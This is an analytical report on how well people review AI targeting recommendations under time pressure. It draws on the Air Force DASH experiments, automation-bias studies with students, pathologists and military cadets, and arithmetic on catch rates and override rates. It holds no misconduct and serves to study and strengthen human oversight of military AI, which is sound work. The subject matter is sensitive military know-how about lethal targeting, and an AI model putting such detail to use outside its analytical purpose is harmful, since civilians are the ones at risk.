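Operators could supervise more vehicles when software did more of the work. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn against treating the numbers of vehicles as fixed limits, because the tasks differed and most studies had no objective measure of performance. Usually an expert watched and judged whether the operator was doing acceptably. A model that penalized missed targets and delays predicted that operators would perform best with two to four armed drones and significantly worse with more than about five.

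An operator can also keep up with the vehicles while making more mistakes. In the experiment with alerts and autopilots, operators spotted 92% of unexpected targets with one drone and 79% with two, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's review, yet two drones still counted as manageable. In one of the studies with four drones, operators had got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and at higher levels of automation they attacked more objects that were not targets. This result matters more for target review than the number of drones, because it concerns wrong approvals.

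### AI-generated courses of action

In most of these experiments, the software flew the vehicles or helped with schedules. The US Air Force is now testing AI that proposes what to do, in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first experiment, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025 where military operators and software developers built prototype tools together.

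The second sprint, in August 2025, compared machines with people. The machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without AI, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The US Department of War reports that two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour and were about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and one change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

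The third sprint, in September 2025, included problems such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes the Air Force's Colonel John Ohlund as saying that the machines produced recommendations up to 90% faster than traditional methods and that the best systems' solutions showed "97 percent viability and tactical validity". At least one algorithm also made fewer errors than the people. This is good evidence for these systems, since a reviewer has less to catch if the machine's plans contain fewer errors than a human planner's.

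Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, says the experiments demonstrated faster and more accurate battle management. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports faster decisions in a related experiment, and Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, covers a further sprint in September.

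Most of these figures measure how quickly machines generate options and how good those options are, not how quickly or accurately people check them. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem, and reading all 6,000 for 45 seconds each would take 75 hours. Nobody needs to read them all, since a commander wants one good plan for each problem. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human machine teaming in battle management* explains that machines explore many courses of action and only some go ahead. But someone or something has to reduce the 300 options to a handful. If software ranks them, the reviewer's choice depends heavily on that ranking, and a better option in 40th place may go unseen.

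The Royal Australian Air Force reports a result from the DASH series that comes closer to measuring human capacity. With AI, people could deal with twice as many operational dilemmas and had three times as many solutions, with no drop in decision quality. The doubling is a large gain and counts against the view that faster decisions must be worse, but it is far smaller than the thirtyfold increase in options in the second sprint. If options increase much faster than the number of problems people can deal with, a smaller share of the machine's output will get human attention.

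### What applies to target review

The older experiments probably apply best to delays and distraction. In the drone study, most of the waiting came from problems the operator had not noticed, and a busy headquarters could similarly miss new information about a target. For example, a message that a family has returned to a building could go unread while the analyst who should read it works through a queue of new recommendations. The recorded review time for each recommendation would look normal, so the headquarters would also need to record how long such messages wait before anyone opens them.

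The fan-out formula also gives the number of targets a desk can keep current when the intelligence supporting each one has an age limit. If the intelligence is good for 24 hours and a fresh check takes one hour, a desk staffed around the clock can maintain at most 24/1 + 1 = 25 targets, or 17 at 70% utilisation. When AI adds targets to the list, it creates more of these checks as well as more initial reviews.

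The capacity figures themselves from the Tomahawk and drone simulators don't apply to checking target identifications. The operators decided which weapon to send, by what route and when, which in a real operation comes after identification and validation. They did not have to investigate whether a target was what the intelligence said it was. Being able to supervise 12 missiles is therefore no evidence that someone can check 12 identifications, in an hour or in any other period.

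Researchers could also score operators' decisions, because the simulators recorded where each missile was and how much fuel it had left. Experts can similarly check whether an AI-generated plan uses aircraft that are in range and carry suitable weapons. But if software identifies a man as a member of an armed group, there may be no known answer to score the reviewer against. The evidence may be ambiguous, and a strike can destroy whatever would have settled the question. Researchers could test reviewers on past cases that were eventually resolved, but these may well be easier than those that never were.

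## How accuracy changes when reviewers have less time

Researchers have measured what people get wrong when they have less time, with and without advice from software, using tasks that have a known answer, such as judging whether two photographs show the same person or whether a scan contains a tumour. None of these tasks is target review, so the direction of the effects and the reasons for them are more likely to apply to target review than the exact numbers are.

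### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People who decide faster tend to make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The usual explanation is that a person gathers evidence bit by bit and decides once it favours one answer strongly enough. Careful people require stronger evidence, but a deadline leads people to accept weaker evidence because they may run out of time if they wait for more.

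Accuracy usually improves most in the first moments of review. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. They were right about 60% of the time after seeing the pair for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% of the time after two seconds. Accuracy changed little more when there was no time limit.

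Advice from software changes where the reviewer starts. Suppose a reviewer knows that 90% of the software's recommendations are correct. Before the reviewer opens the file, the odds that a recommendation is correct are already 9 to 1. The reviewer then studies the evidence and decides as soon as the odds reach T to 1 in either direction. If the evidence arrives steadily and the reviewer weighs it correctly, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer approves is:

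missed share = (O − 1/T) / (T − 1/T)

O is the starting odds, in this case 9. The formula comes from sequential testing theory, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The table assumes that a reviewer who wants to be 99% certain needs 60 seconds on average.

| Certainty required (and overall accuracy) | Average review time | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 seconds | 91% |
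| 98% | 43 seconds | 82% |
| 95% | 19 seconds | 53% |
| 90% | 0 seconds | 0% |

Cutting the review from 60 seconds to 19 lowers overall accuracy by only four percentage points but lowers the catch rate by 38. Most recommendations are correct, so a reviewer who catches few errors can still be right nearly all the time. In the last row, the reviewer is 90% sure that each recommendation is correct before looking at it, and therefore approves everything. The reviewer trusts the software exactly as much as its accuracy warrants, so this is not automation bias.

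A reviewer can avoid this by requiring more certainty for an approval than for a rejection, which makes sense if a wrong approval may kill a family and a wrong rejection only delays an attack. But reaching that certainty takes time, which a deadline limits. Real people don't weigh evidence this neatly, and the seconds in the table are invented. The prediction worth testing is that time pressure lowers the catch rate much more than it lowers overall accuracy.

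### Experiments with AI advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which people recruited online solved logic puzzles, choosing a medicine for a sick alien by following written rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point. The main results come from an experiment with 316 people. Some saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, and the others saw none. The table gives the averages without and with the timer, and "bad advice" in the table means wrong or inferior recommendations.

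| When people saw the AI's advice | Accuracy score | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Before answering | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After a first answer of their own | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

The results fit the prediction when people saw the advice first. Their accuracy score fell by only three points, but the share of bad advice they rejected fell from 59% to 41%. Someone who looked only at the accuracy score would have concluded that the timer did almost no harm.

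The same table supports using AI assistance under time pressure. A time limit lowered accuracy by 15 points among people without assistance, five times the drop among people with it. If reviewers are going to be rushed anyway, sound advice protects their average accuracy. This argument is weaker for target review, because the reviewer is there to catch the cases where the advice is unsound.

The timer did not have this effect in every version of the experiment. Some people received a random mix of the three arrangements, and the share of bad advice they followed fell from 50% to 44% with the timer. In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Those who saw the advice first followed bad advice 56% of the time with the timer and 51% without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

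One reason may be that people who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after it was removed. If reviewers do the same, a rushed week could make review worse in the quieter weeks that follow, although a 20-minute session is weak evidence for that.

#### Reliance on advice and acceptance of errors

People can rely more on software without accepting more of its errors, because most of the advice they take is correct. Hua and colleagues measured reliance and acceptance of errors separately. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, and could then change their own. Participants knew that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

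Participants relied more on the advice when they had less time. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. The advice raised overall accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9% and helped most when people had two seconds.

When the system was wrong, its advice made people less accurate at every time limit. Their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look. The larger fall at two seconds was expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each person saw only two system errors at each time limit, so Hua and colleagues could have missed a real effect. The results of an initial version with easier faces also followed the expected pattern but were not significant.

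Participants were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Those who had been guessing switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of the pairs it got wrong. Those who had been definitely sure switched on 6.7% of pairs, whether the system was right or wrong. Switching depended on how confident participants already were, and apparently not on the quality of the advice. This may be partly because they could not look at the faces again. A reviewer who can reopen the image, and has time to, has a better chance of noticing the error.

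The system alone would have scored 92.3%, compared with the 78.9% that people achieved with its help. The participants overruled many correct verdicts and also accepted wrong ones. Removing the reviewer could therefore raise average accuracy if the system is as accurate in the field as in the test, but it would also remove any chance of catching the 7.7% of verdicts that the system gets wrong.

Time pressure affects even experienced reviewers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years in the field. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Without AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the average error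 was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, which was not a significant difference.

The professionals gave the AI more weight when they were rushed. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often someone placed an image on the correct side of a medically important threshold, then moved to the wrong side after bad advice. This was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition.

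The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. With 19 cases in each group, that difference is suggestive at best. Still, rushed people may move further towards wrong advice when they do follow it, and a count of accepted errors would not show this. In targeting, an equivalent might be accepting a casualty estimate of two when the right figure is 20, rather than an estimate of five when the right figure is eight.

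Across both conditions, the AI's advice turned 38 correct judgements about the threshold into wrong ones and 29 wrong judgements into correct ones, but it reduced the average error of the estimates. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on what the estimate is used to decide. More experienced professionals relied on the AI less.

#### When time pressure lowers reliance

Time pressure can also make people take less advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023) in which people answered first, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise. Giving people less time to revise usually lowered their reliance on the AI, while giving them less time to study the problem before their first answer had no consistent effect. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support for emergency medicine, describes a similar result, in which people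 with more time to decide were more likely to drop their first answer and accept the AI's.

A plausible explanation is that changing one's mind takes time, so people on a deadline tend to keep whatever answer is already in place. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, that was the person's own answer. In target review, it is usually the software's label, which the reviewer sees on opening the file. If this explanation is right, a deadline will make reviewers less likely to overrule the software when they see its label before forming their own judgement.

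Researchers interpret some of the older evidence differently. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, with or without automated advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite this study as evidence of reduced reliance under time pressure. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), who ran their own experiment on military cadets and officers, emphasise that participants in the luggage study agreed with many incorrect recommendations. These readings can both be true, since people can take less advice overall and still accept many incorrect recommendations.

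*Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure reliance on AI, cites Swaroop, Hua, Rosbach and their colleagues, among others, as "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance. That is a fair summary of overall reliance in those experiments, but it is too strong for acceptance of wrong advice, which rose clearly in one arrangement of the alien puzzles and did not rise significantly in the experiments on faces or tumour cells.

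Accuracy fell with less time in the design closest to target review, in which people only accept or reject advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested this with automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds instead of 25, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Salatino and colleagues add that the participants detected fewer of the automation's errors.

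Tatasciore and Loft also varied transparency, or how much the display showed about the basis for the advice. More transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit. Adding an explanation to the display is probably worthwhile, but it can't replace review time because reviewers need time to read and use it.

#### Longer tasks and the order of work

Most of these decisions take seconds, whereas reviewing a target folder involves reading documents. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) studied a task more like reading a folder. They asked 393 people to decide whether a town should accept a company's proposal to deal with water pollution it had caused, and to justify their decision in an essay. Participants had seven documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness. Some had 10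 minutes and others had 30. Depending on their group, they could ask an AI chatbot about the documents at the start, throughout, near the end, or never.

When people had ten minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. They scored 3.80 with early access and 3.49 with continuous access, compared with 2.75 with no chatbot. The score was the number of valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of the documents' trustworthiness, minus mistakes. When people had 30 minutes, those who started without the chatbot tended to do better.

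The extra 20 minutes greatly helped people who began alone but only modestly helped those who began with the chatbot. With ample time, those who began with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Giving analysts longer to review each target may therefore help little if they begin by reading the software's summary. Zhi and colleagues did not test whether people caught the chatbot's errors, and they saw no case of it misrepresenting a document when they tried it beforehand.

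Swaroop and colleagues found a similar benefit from working alone first, in an exploratory analysis of people who tended to follow bad advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored about 70% when they answered before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw the advice first. Answering first took longer, so a reviewer under a strict deadline may not have time for the independence that Ghanem recommends.

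In all of the experiments above, researchers controlled how much time people had, but *Raising the Stakes* (2025) examines how long people chose to spend on diagnoses. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer relied less on the AI. They were less likely to follow it when it was right (odds ratio 0.58) and more likely to keep their own correct answer when it was wrong (odds ratio 3.09).

In the high-stakes group, the second association almost vanished. The pattern may also arise because people slow down when they disagree with the AI or find a case hard. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that spending longer on a file improved the reviewer's decision.

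### Review speed in radiology, patents, baggage screening and insurance

*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya et al., 2015) is one of the few direct tests of professionals working faster than usual. Five radiologists each read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without AI advice, some at normal speed and others at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (about 27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse when they read faster.

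The number of major misses in a department would rise by more than the miss rate does, because a faster radiologist also reads more scans. A radiologist who reads 10 scans an hour with a 10% miss rate makes one major miss an hour, compared with more than five at 20 scans an hour and a 27% miss rate. The same arithmetic applies to a target reviewer whose decision rate doubles.

The experiment had only five radiologists, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found more errors on longer shifts with heavier caseloads in about 2.9 million examinations from routine practice. Their result is in the same direction as the experiment's but does not replicate it, because fatigue and the mix of cases also differ between quiet and busy shifts.

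Naito's discussion of patent examiners shows the effect of having less time over years rather than in a single sitting. Examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain why they then grant weaker patents. They also grant more patents, so their errors lean towards approval. An office would tend to produce this bias if refusals took more work to justify than grants, and so would a military headquarters that required written reasons only for rejecting targets.

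#### Why screeners miss rare items

Airport screeners look at thousands of bags and almost never see a weapon. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) imitated this by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

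The volunteers missed these tools because people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner, not because of a deadline. When tools were rare, the volunteers gave up on a typical image in less time than they needed, on average, to find a tool that was there. In terms of the trade-off, rarity lowered the threshold for answering "nothing here".

Part of the effect may come from people pressing the button too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that misses of rare targets mostly disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that many misses remained in more complex, baggage-like images even with that option. An undo button is a simple precaution for any reviewer, but it helps only if they notice the mistake before the weapon reaches its target.

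In target review, the rare item is the wrong recommendation, and better software makes it rarer. Suppose reviewers of 1,000 recommendations missed errors at the rates in the luggage experiment. They would approve 16 wrong recommendations if the software made 100 errors, and three if it made ten. The better software is still much safer, but a tenfold drop in errors reduces wrong approvals only about fivefold, because reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

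Airports counter this by inserting artificial images of weapons among the real bags, which keeps screeners looking and records how many they find. A headquarters could insert wrong recommendations in the same way, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on them. These planted errors would need to resemble the software's real mistakes.

#### Insurance claims denied in batches

The best-known case of very fast human approval concerns the US health insurer Cigna. In the ProPublica investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported on a system called PxDx, which compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When a claim didn't match, a company doctor was asked to sign off on the denial. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000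 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of work. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could submit 50 denials at once in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files. The average is therefore low because doctors skipped checks, not because they checked each claim quickly.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, used simple code matching rather than AI, and took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. If a denial follows mechanically from a published list, a doctor's reading of the file might add little. The objection is that a doctor's signature suggests an individual medical judgement. The 1.2-second average is good evidence that doctors mostly made no such judgement, but it doesn't show how many of the denials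 were wrong.

### How long drivers need to take back control

A driver whose car has been steering itself has to work out again what is happening on the road before taking over. Researchers have timed this, and their results are sometimes used to estimate how quickly a person can make sense of any automated system.

Handover times in automated cars vary with what researchers measure. Popular Science's *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars* reports an experiment in which handovers between driver and car took from two to 26 seconds when there was no emergency. Schwarz, in a paper on automated driving, cites data in which a driver may need about 15 seconds to take back control of a highly automated car and as many as 40 to steady it completely.

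Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* uses driver studies to argue for a five-second minimum before lethal engagements. It gives shorter times for awareness, stating that drivers cannot build even minimal awareness in less than about three seconds and that more time brings worthwhile gains up to about seven seconds. It does not name the studies behind those two figures. The figures concern how soon awareness begins to form, a lower standard than being able to judge whether the automation has made a mistake.

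The variation between drivers matters as much as the typical time. The study that found the range of two to 26 seconds recommends against designing systems around the average response. If a car allows only the average time, slower drivers will not have regained control when it runs out. Similarly, if a headquarters set review time by its average analyst, slower analysts and anyone with an unusually difficult case would have to decide before they had finished their review.

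Drivers also have advantages that a target reviewer lacks. They already know how to drive, the road is in front of them, and they can see at a glance whether a lorry is braking. A reviewer who looks at a rooftop for seven seconds may understand the picture and still not know whose radio the antennas serve. Driver studies are most relevant to someone who supervises a weapon already in flight and may need to stop it, but they provide very little evidence about how long it takes to check an identification.

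### Why there is no single minimum number of seconds

Even without time pressure, the tasks in these studies take very different amounts of time. People usually compare two unfamiliar faces in five or six seconds. They took about 80 seconds on the alien puzzles, where every necessary fact was on the screen. In a pilot test for Zhi and colleagues, volunteers took 20 minutes on average to work through seven documents and write their essay. Reviewing a target recommendation could involve all three kinds of work: comparing a face, applying a rule and reading a file.

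Some of the time limits in the experiments have little to do with how long good judgement takes. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper on the same pathology experiment, explains how the researchers chose the ten-second countdown. They first estimated, from hand movements and mental preparation, that a person needs about seven seconds to enter an answer. Pilot participants found this too short, so the researchers used the average time of the fastest participants instead. They wanted the limit to create pressure and did not intend it as a safe amount of time for the task.

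The pressure also takes a different form. A countdown limits the time for each image, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases waiting. A reviewer with a queue can spend more time on a difficult file by spending less on the others, so the average review time would not measure the time spent on difficult files.

People search less thoroughly when they seldom find anything, so reviewers given the same time may catch a smaller share of errors when the software makes fewer of them. Rare errors also make that share harder to verify. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a headquarters has to find out whether each of 10,000 recommendations was correct to get 100 errors on which to judge its reviewers.

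How much time a reviewer can usefully spend also depends on the evidence on the screen. A reviewer who sees only an overhead image and the label "command post" may learn everything useful in 15 seconds, but ten more minutes could expose an error if the screen also includes the intercepts, their dates and a link to the raw recordings.

The minimum review time also depends on how many wrong approvals are acceptable, which experiments can't determine. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors in one minute, 80% in five and 85% in 20. To choose among these times, someone must decide whether preventing more mistaken attacks justifies the longer review. A commander could reasonably require 20 minutes for a house full of people and one minute for a tank in an empty field.

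An armed force could find suitable review times by testing its own reviewers on past cases with known answers, using several time limits and realistic error rates. It would need to record separately the share of bad recommendations that reviewers catch and the share of sound ones they reject. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute, because in the alien puzzles it barely fell when people had less time, even though they followed far more bad advice.

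It is easier to show that a review time is too short than to show that it is long enough. An adult reads English prose at roughly 240 words a minute, which is about 80 words in 20 seconds or 180 in 45 seconds. In that time, a reviewer may be able to read a short summary and look at a picture, but cannot read a folder of several pages. If the evidence that would expose an error is on page four, even a skilled reviewer needs more time.

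## Experiments with AI targeting advice, including on soldiers

Lawyers and ethicists who write about AI in targeting often expect people to defer to it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that operators may become passive recipients of a machine's output. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that this assumption risks becoming conventional wisdom because scholars repeat it, often without evidence from targeting. People are frequently reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as they are in a decision to bomb a building.

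Five studies have tested how people respond to advice about whom or what to attack, and three of them recruited soldiers or officer cadets. Their results appear to conflict.

### When people follow wrong advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion. They answered again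 and then chose whether to fire a missile.

Participants did not know that the robot's opinion was random. It disagreed with them in half of the rounds, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. When the robot agreed, they nearly always kept their answer, so the average drop over all 12 rounds would be about half as large, roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

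Holbrook and colleagues find this degree of trust striking, since the robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and then contradicted them half the time. But participants had little chance to discover that its advice was worthless, because nobody told them which answers were right. If their errors are independent, someone who is right 65% of the time should expect even a robot that is right 90% of the time to disagree in 38% of rounds, or four or five out of 12, compared with the six that participants saw. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given that mistaken belief, it made sense to change their answers. A target reviewer who seldom learns whether an approved strike was justified would have similar trouble correcting a false belief about the software.

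Participants who kept their answers after a disagreement had initially been more confident in them (66 out of 100 in the laboratory, compared with 49 for those who changed their answers). They were also less willing to abandon an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", so wrong advice to attack may be somewhat less persuasive than wrong advice to hold fire. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box. This makes the result more relevant to targeting software, which has no humanlike appearance.

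#### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

People in the drone simulations had only their memory to check the robot against, but participants in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) had pictures. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Participants practised on five aircraft and then judged ten more, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could revise their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

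People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. The evidence on the most knowledgeable people is thin, however, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

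Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, where participants could verify the advice from the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the comparison group in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, as shares of all the rounds they analysed, including those where the AI was right.

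This is encouraging evidence about soldiers. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the result, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove this, and other explanations are plausible. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would achieve. People who can do a task need less advice, although the difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores. The public also took part in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, participants who knew more about it should have followed wrong advice less often, but the analysis found no significant effect of this kind. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate,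 appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

The cadets changed their answer more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6%). The young members of the public made almost no distinction. The cadets' response was sensible, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An armed force that exaggerated how thoroughly it had tested its software could therefore mislead even careful officers.

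The 8.3% also understates the share of AI errors that these cadets would miss, because it leaves out cadets who misidentified an aircraft and then heard the AI give the same wrong answer, which gave them no reason to switch. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, then when the AI was wrong, 23% of first answers would already match its error and about another 8% would change to match it. The cadets would therefore miss about 31% of the AI's errors and catch about 69%.

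### When people discount advice

The largest study of soldiers suggests the opposite of the drone simulations. In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross (2026) rebuilt the interface of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants faced simulated scenarios in which the intelligence on a target came from either AI or human analysts (Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*).

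Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers. The study's abstract, reproduced in security expert Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

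This experiment deserves considerable weight because no other in this group combines so many military participants with an interface modelled on a real targeting system. Its results make it hard to argue that soldiers automatically trust a recommendation more because a machine produced it. But it compares two sources of advice, and people can trust both too much. If participants approved 90% of the strikes recommended by human officers and 80% of those recommended by AI, but only 70% of each were justified, they would look averse to the AI while still approving too many of its recommendations. And if the AI was less accurate than the officers, trusting it less would be good judgement rather than algorithm aversion.

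#### Labels on video

Australian cadets seem to have paid little attention to AI advice, good or bad. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2026), 81 officer cadets operated a simulated remote weapon that protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip finish. The cadets were allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels like those produced by object-recognition software.

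The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on what they saw themselves, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. Doing this would protect reviewers from incorrect labels, but they would also lose the benefit of correct ones.

The cadets did not always judge the footage correctly by eye. In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, as is usual for this type of analysis, cadets watching the sharper footage decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but only 29% of the time when the person had a camera, meaning they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have improved the camera decisions a great deal but did not noticeably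 do so. In the other set, with guns and phones, the same calculation gives between 87% and 98% correct, so labels could have improved those decisions only slightly.

The experiment detected no effect, but with 81 participants it could also have missed a moderate one. In the sharper rifle-and-camera footage, the statistical uncertainty is wide enough that correct labels could have raised or lowered an accuracy of 50% by about ten points.

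#### The rate at which cadets rejected correct advice

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, which they defined as failing to follow correct AI advice. They classified 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's this way, and concluded that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

These percentages probably overstate aversion by a wide margin. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have included it. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516, so they appear to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Because the advice was right half the time, the AI and the cadet should have agreed in about half of all rounds. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then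 count as failing to follow correct advice.

Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate a participant's distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answer. A better measure would count only the rounds in which the participant was wrong and the AI was right. Until someone publishes that number, the experiment is better evidence about how often cadets accept bad advice than about how often they refuse good advice.

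### Approval rates and caught errors

Someone who hears that soldiers approve fewer AI recommendations might conclude that they are catching the machine's mistakes. The conclusion does not follow, because the override rate mixes the rejection of wrong recommendations with the rejection of sound ones:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × share of sound recommendations rejected

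Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reject 400. The table shows how much the quality of their review could vary.

| How reviewers choose what to reject | Catch rate | Sound recommendations rejected | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reject only sound recommendations | 0% | 44% | 100 |
| They reject at random | 40% | 40% | 60 |
| They find every error, and reject some sound ones too | 100% | 33% | 0 |

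All three groups have an override rate of 40%. Even random rejection reduces the number of wrong approvals, because fewer attacks go ahead, but each approved attack is still 10% likely to be a mistake. *Black Box Warfare* measured willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to recognise a bad one.

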